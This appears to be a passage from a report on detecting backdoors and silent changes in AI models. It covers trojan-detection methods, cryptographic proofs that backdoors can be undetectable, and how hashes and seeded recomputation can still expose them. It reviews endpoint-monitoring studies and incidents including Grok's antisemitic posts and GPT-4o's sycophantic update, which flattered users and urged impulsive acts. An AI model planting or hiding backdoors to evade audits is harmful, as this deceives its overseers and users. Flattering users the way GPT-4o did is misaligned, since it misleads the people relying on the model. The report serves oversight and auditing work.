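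*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, compares two main strategies. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It was fast and did best on small models when the team had a reference set of similar ones, but it was much less effective on large models, where the traces of a backdoor were no longer statistically significant. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor. It required far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. Detecting backdoors in large language models remained an unsolved problem, because these models accept so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

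In one experiment within the programme, a simple test on a language model's activations did much better. It distinguished inputs that set off a backdoor from those that didn't, with an average AUC of 0.935 at the best layer. But the researchers had trained the test on labelled examples that contained the trigger, and an auditor who had such examples would already know about the backdoor.

The programme also found what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, weaknesses that nobody planted. A classifier trained mostly on images of cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise cows, and an attacker can exploit this as if it were a backdoor. A detector with access only to the finished model may be unable to tell such a flaw from tampering. A developer who has an earlier snapshot can test the suspicious input on both versions. If the earlier version responds the same way, the weakness predates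 the interval under investigation.

### What cryptographers have proved about backdoors

Better detectors may improve on these results, but some kinds of model have a limit that no detector can pass, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a client who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. Their example is a bank that buys a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it.

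"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The paper proves separate results for a client who can only query the model and for one who can read its weights.

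If secure digital signatures exist, the company can give any classifier a backdoor that a client limited to queries cannot feasibly detect. The altered classifier behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, so finding a triggering input without the key would require forging a signature. Even a tester who can query both the original and the altered model has no feasible way to find a single input on which they differ, so no realistic number of test questions would reveal the backdoor, and neither would statistical tests on the outputs.

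The result for a client who can read the weights is stronger but much narrower. It covers only two simple types of model, one built on random Fourier features (random wave-like functions of the input) and the other a network with a single hidden layer of random units. The company follows the standard training procedure on the client's own data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. The client cannot detect the tampering even by inspecting the weights, the training data and those random numbers. The proof for the Fourier model assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The proof for the network assumes that a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph, is hard to find.

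Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the white-box result to networks with many layers. Their backdoor works the other way round from Goldwasser's. The trainer can make a large change to any input and get almost the same output, which could produce a false match in a system that compares images. The proof requires three conditions:

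- The first layer is a fixed matrix of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, which compresses n input values to m.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences beyond set limits.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, as pixel values are.

Under these conditions, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring some slowly growing factors. This bound applies to every possible test, however much computing power it uses, and doesn't assume that any problem is hard to compute. If the first layer compresses a million values to 100, the bound is about 0.01, and a tester shown one model, equally likely to be honest or backdoored, could classify it correctly at most 50.5% of the time. With only tenfold compression, that limit rises to 66%, which gives the attacker a much weaker guarantee.

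Bogdanov and colleagues use the lattice assumption to prove that nobody without the secret can efficiently find pairs of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close as those the backdoor's owner can find, and that the owner's advantage grows roughly as 2^(n/m). Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove anything comparable. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in the Fourier model an outsider can efficiently do better than the owner of the key, so the backdoor there is undetectable but of little use.

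Neither white-box proof covers ordinary large language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 extension that covers some language models, but it requires even untampered models to contain deliberately scrambled circuits, and it is far from practical.

### Why an earlier snapshot still helps

The proofs do not rule out detecting the change by comparing the model with a trusted earlier file. Undetectability means that the altered model looks like one that honest training could have produced, but its bytes still differ from those in the earlier file.

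Two sequences of 256 coin tosses can be visibly different even if nobody can tell which came from a fair coin and which from a cheat who imitates one perfectly. Similarly, if somebody replaces a saved model with one that has an undetectable backdoor, the hash changes, and the log has no entry to account for it. Even the signature-based backdoor, which no feasible set of queries could expose, alters the file because it adds something to the stored model.

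An authorised retraining from scratch removes this advantage. Every weight changes, the log has an entry, and the new hash is expected to differ. The developer must then determine whether honest training could have produced the new weights, and no efficient inspection of the weights can establish this for the models covered by the white-box proofs. The earlier snapshot helps little because its training used different random numbers.

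Comparing snapshots can reveal more when an existing model is trained further. The first layer in Bogdanov's construction stays fixed during training, so its hash should not change if the update starts from a trusted snapshot. Inserting a backdoor in that layer during the update would change the hash.

For a retraining from scratch, the remaining check is to recompute the run, but an ordinary recomputation can miss a backdoor. If the trainer chose random numbers that create the backdoor and recorded them accurately, the re-run will match. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them properly, or that several independent servers generate them jointly. A developer could do something similar internally by taking the seed from a public random value released after the engineers have finalized the code and data, and expanding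 it with a standard generator.

Such a check also requires both sides to agree on the training procedure in advance. Goldwasser and colleagues note that verification is much harder when the client relies on the provider's expertise as well as its computers, because the provider then chooses the procedure the client would have to check.

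## Unannounced changes found in deployed systems

Most reported detection rates come from models that researchers altered themselves. Researchers who monitor commercial endpoints have no list of the real changes to check their alarms against, and providers rarely supply one on request.

### Monitoring live endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each 24-hour window of responses with the one before it and flagged only very large shifts. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

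| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year | Endpoints | Combined observation (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
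| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

The average endpoint was in the study for only about 12 weeks. At the overall rate, an endpoint would have a suspected change about once every 14 months. The rates for individual providers are much less certain because most are based on only a few events. Two of the 37 changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so there may have been only 35 separate events.

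Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download, but most endpoints in the study served such models. If all the OpenAI, xAI and Azure endpoints served closed models and the rest served open ones, the open models changed about 1.1 times a year and the closed ones about 0.3 times. This gap is large, but it is based on only three changes to closed models. The published weights of an open model stay the same, so the changes to open models must come from the host, which may have switched to another version, rounded the weights differently or changed its software or hardware.

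In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about changes they had suspected earlier. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* reports a shorter trial of B3IT, the method based on border prompts. The researchers queried 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. This monitoring began before their search of 131 endpoints for border prompts, and the 53 came from a different set of 93. They counted a change when an endpoint's answers stayed close to the baseline for at least four days and then differed clearly from it for at least four more, which happened on eight endpoints.

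The public changelog of the hosting company Together AI confirms one of the eight. On 29 January 2026, the company began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Two other hosts may have similarly replaced a DeepSeek model, since Together AI had redirected requests for the same model a few days earlier. The confirmed case shows that B3IT can detect the replacement of a whole model on a live endpoint, which is much easier than detecting the light fine-tuning in its laboratory tests.

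### Interpreting the alarms

Neither study can give a false-alarm rate or a miss rate for live endpoints, because neither has a list of the real changes. Even a correct alarm may be caused by something other than a change to the weights, such as the hardware change at Parasail. On one Chutes endpoint, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think the cause was a superficial change to the tokenizer.

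A period without alarms doesn't prove that an endpoint is stable. OpenAI's endpoints produced no alarms in 6.9 years of combined observation, but they could still have had detectable changes at a rate of up to about 0.4 a year. Smaller changes could have been more frequent, since the alarm rule was strict. Brief changes are also easy to miss. A change that lasts six hours affects only 6 of the 24 samples in a window, so it moves the average a quarter as far as a permanent change would. B3IT excludes any change that the provider reverses within four days.

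An open-weight model offers a firmer baseline because a tester can compare an endpoint's output with that of the published weights. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used Model Equality Testing to check 31 endpoints at nine providers, each serving one of four Llama models. They found that 11 produced a different distribution of answers from Meta's weights. At the 5% false-alarm rate used in their simulations, the test would flag only one or two by chance. Some endpoints differed more from Meta's weights than a completely different language model would have.

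Those results are now historical, and they show differences between hosts, not changes over time. An endpoint could have differed from Meta's weights since launch. The cause could have been quantisation, a watermark, fine-tuning or a mistake in the sampling settings.

### What providers disclose

Outsiders could interpret these alarms much better if providers published complete records of their updates. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall assessed what providers publish, using a 29-question scorecard called the Silent Updates Scorecard. The questions cover version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models, and whether outsiders can connect a safety evaluation to the model in service. They scored nine companies that offer their own models and, on four separate questions, seven companies that host other developers' models.

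The nine developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta scored lowest, with 8. Meta's score may be low partly because its service was available only as a preview or through a waiting list for part of the study.

All nine developers offer versioned names, and seven publish numerical safety results. Only two list which dated version each general name currently points to. DeepSeek's general name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months. Seven of the nine developers also run a chatbot, and none of them discloses which dated version the chatbot uses.

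None of the nine developers lets an outsider match the model in service to its published evaluation, partly because of how the models are named. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but programmers can request "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and OpenAI does not say in the report which dated version it tested. Anthropic comes closest because it names a fixed version in its evaluations, but customers have to take its word that this version is the one in service.

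Changelogs are more common but often leave out information a monitor would need. Eight of the nine developers keep one, mostly to announce new models and prices, and only two mark changes that affect safety. Among the hosts, only Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model, so a customer who detects a change at another host can't easily find out whether quantisation caused it.

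Replicate, another host, identifies each deployed model by a hash and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall argue that this lets an evaluator confirm later that the model is identical to the one tested. Replicate's system shows that such records are practical, but the customer still has to trust Replicate to run the files that match the hash.

Contracts may also discourage outside testing. Six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through clauses on competing products that could cover it. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing by researchers and auditors.

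One person scored all the companies. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score, but did not score the companies independently, so there is no measure of how often two raters would agree. The scores also cover only what companies make public, so a developer could keep an excellent internal update log and still score badly.

### Legal duties to record changes

According to Abraham and Bucknall, the EU AI Act requires documentation, transparency and post-release monitoring for general-purpose models and for those that pose systemic risks. The accompanying Code of Practice adds measures on documenting models, monitoring them and reporting updates. But these rules often refer to a "material" or "substantial" change without clearly defining how large a change must be to require disclosure or a new evaluation.

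The European Commission's guidelines give an indicative threshold for a substantial modification, based on computing power. Abraham and Bucknall note that this threshold applies mainly to fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to the rest of a deployed system. It is also poorly suited to small changes with large effects. Planting a backdoor by editing a few neurons may take far less computing power than ordinary fine-tuning, and rewriting a system prompt takes none.

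They propose three kinds of trigger instead:

- **Capability:** A provider would have to evaluate the model again if its benchmark results or refusals shifted beyond a set limit, or if it gained a dangerous ability.
- **Drift:** A provider would have to update its documentation if the model's answers to a large set of fixed prompts moved too far from their earlier distribution.
- **Components:** A provider would have to log and disclose any change to parts such as the system prompt, filters, routing or tools within a fixed time.

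These triggers would cover many changes that a threshold based on computing power would miss. A dormant backdoor could still fail to set off the first two, and the third would not cover it because the proposed list of components leaves out the weights. Adding the weights to that list, with a new root hash for every change, would close this gap for any provider that reports honestly.

### Incidents the companies have explained

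Companies' own accounts of incidents provide details that outside monitoring cannot, although the companies choose what to publish. The table lists six cases, two of which involved several separate faults.

| Incident | What changed | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | System prompt | Briefly | Users noticed biased answers |
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | A few hours | Users noticed irrelevant political replies |
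| Grok, July 2025 | Code that supplied instructions | 16 hours | Grok posted antisemitic messages |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights | About five days | User feedback and internal monitoring |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Routing and text-generation software | 30 days until the first fix for the longest fault | User complaints |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | A default setting, the handling of past reasoning, and the system prompt | 34, 15 and 4 days | User complaints |

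Of the six cases, only the GPT-4o update changed a model's weights, and OpenAI had authorised it. None of the companies describes an unlogged change to weights. All six cases were discovered because the model's behaviour visibly got worse, which a well-hidden edit to the weights would not cause, so unlogged changes may be rare or may have gone undetected.

### Grok's instructions

In February 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed the system prompt without approval, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

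On 14 May, somebody changed the prompt again, and Grok began answering unrelated questions with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement that the change was unauthorised and had bypassed the company's review process. The replies stopped within a few hours, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

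xAI has not said whether its update log recorded either edit. It gave the time of the May edit as about 3:15 in the morning, which suggests that some technical record existed. A program that regularly compared the hash of the prompt in use with that of the last approved prompt could have caught both edits within minutes. After the May incident, xAI began to publish Grok's prompts and promised further checks and a monitoring team on duty at all hours. Outsiders can compare the published prompts with one another, but can't confirm that Grok is using them.

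In July, the fault was in the code that supplied Grok's instructions. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that an update on the night of 7 July had added outdated instructions to those Grok received, and that this lasted 16 hours. During that time Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic messages. xAI has not said how it logged this update. Hashing only the stored prompt file could miss instructions that other code adds later, so the hash needs to cover all the instructions that reach the model.

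xAI also said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Outsiders had no snapshots of the weights with which to check this. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions a few days earlier, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Czopek considers it likely that both the instructions and Grok's training contributed to the posts.

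### An authorised update to GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It tried too hard to please users, validating their doubts, encouraging their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be fairly subtle. This was therefore a silent update, although OpenAI had reviewed it before launch and authorised its release.

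By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release, OpenAI knew that something was wrong. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's test results had mostly looked good before the release, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

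OpenAI needed to test the old and new versions on a fixed set of questions that invite flattery or agreement with bad decisions. Comparing hashes or output distributions would only have confirmed a change it already knew it had made. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not added a test for it to its release process. It said afterwards that it was adding one.

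### Faults in serving Claude

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults that made the company's Claude models worse. All three were in the serving systems, so comparing hashes of the weights would not have revealed them.

The longest-lasting fault began on 5 August 2025, when a routing error started sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed traffic among servers, which greatly increased the number of misrouted requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

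Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback and did not investigate until late in the month. It began deploying a fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. Its tests had missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still gives a final answer good enough to pass. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

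Anthropic evidently had records of these changes, since it could date the deployments that caused them. But having records was not enough, because when complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

An outside tester would have struggled to detect the routing error early, when it affected 0.8% of requests. The tester would have needed 373 independent requests for a 95% chance that at least one was misrouted, and would then have had to recognise the effect. Once the error affected 16% of requests, 18 would have been enough for the same chance. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the one before, so sending many in one conversation would have helped much less. Anthropic could have found the error more directly by comparing the server that handled each request with the one that should have received it.

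Two more faults came from deployments on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally made the model produce very unlikely tokens, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters, a simple comparison that would probably have caught the more obvious cases.

The other fault was a software bug that could make the server discard the most likely next token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the original problem. The bug affected only certain batch sizes and models, and the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. To catch it before release, Anthropic would have had to compare the fast, approximate method of selecting likely tokens with an exact one under live-service conditions.

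### Changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic had similar trouble in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its programming tool. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced a month of complaints to three changes in the software around Anthropic's models. The API was unaffected, so even a perfect monitor of its endpoints would have raised no alarm.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code used, to reduce long delays. It announced the change in the program, but many users found the results worse, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. Its own tests comparing the settings had detected slightly lower performance at the new one, which the company had accepted in exchange for speed.

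A change on 26 March was supposed to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept clearing it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. Replaying long recorded sessions on the old and new versions of the program could have exposed the bug if some included a pause of more than an hour.

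On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of Claude's answers. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers ran broader tests while removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop for two models. They removed the length limit on 20 April. Running the broader tests before release would have caught the problem, and Anthropic now plans to run such tests for every change to the Claude Code prompt.

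The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The company published its explanation on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change. It rejected suggestions that it had not been open with users and told Fortune (2026) that the problems had specific technical causes, which it had documented in full.
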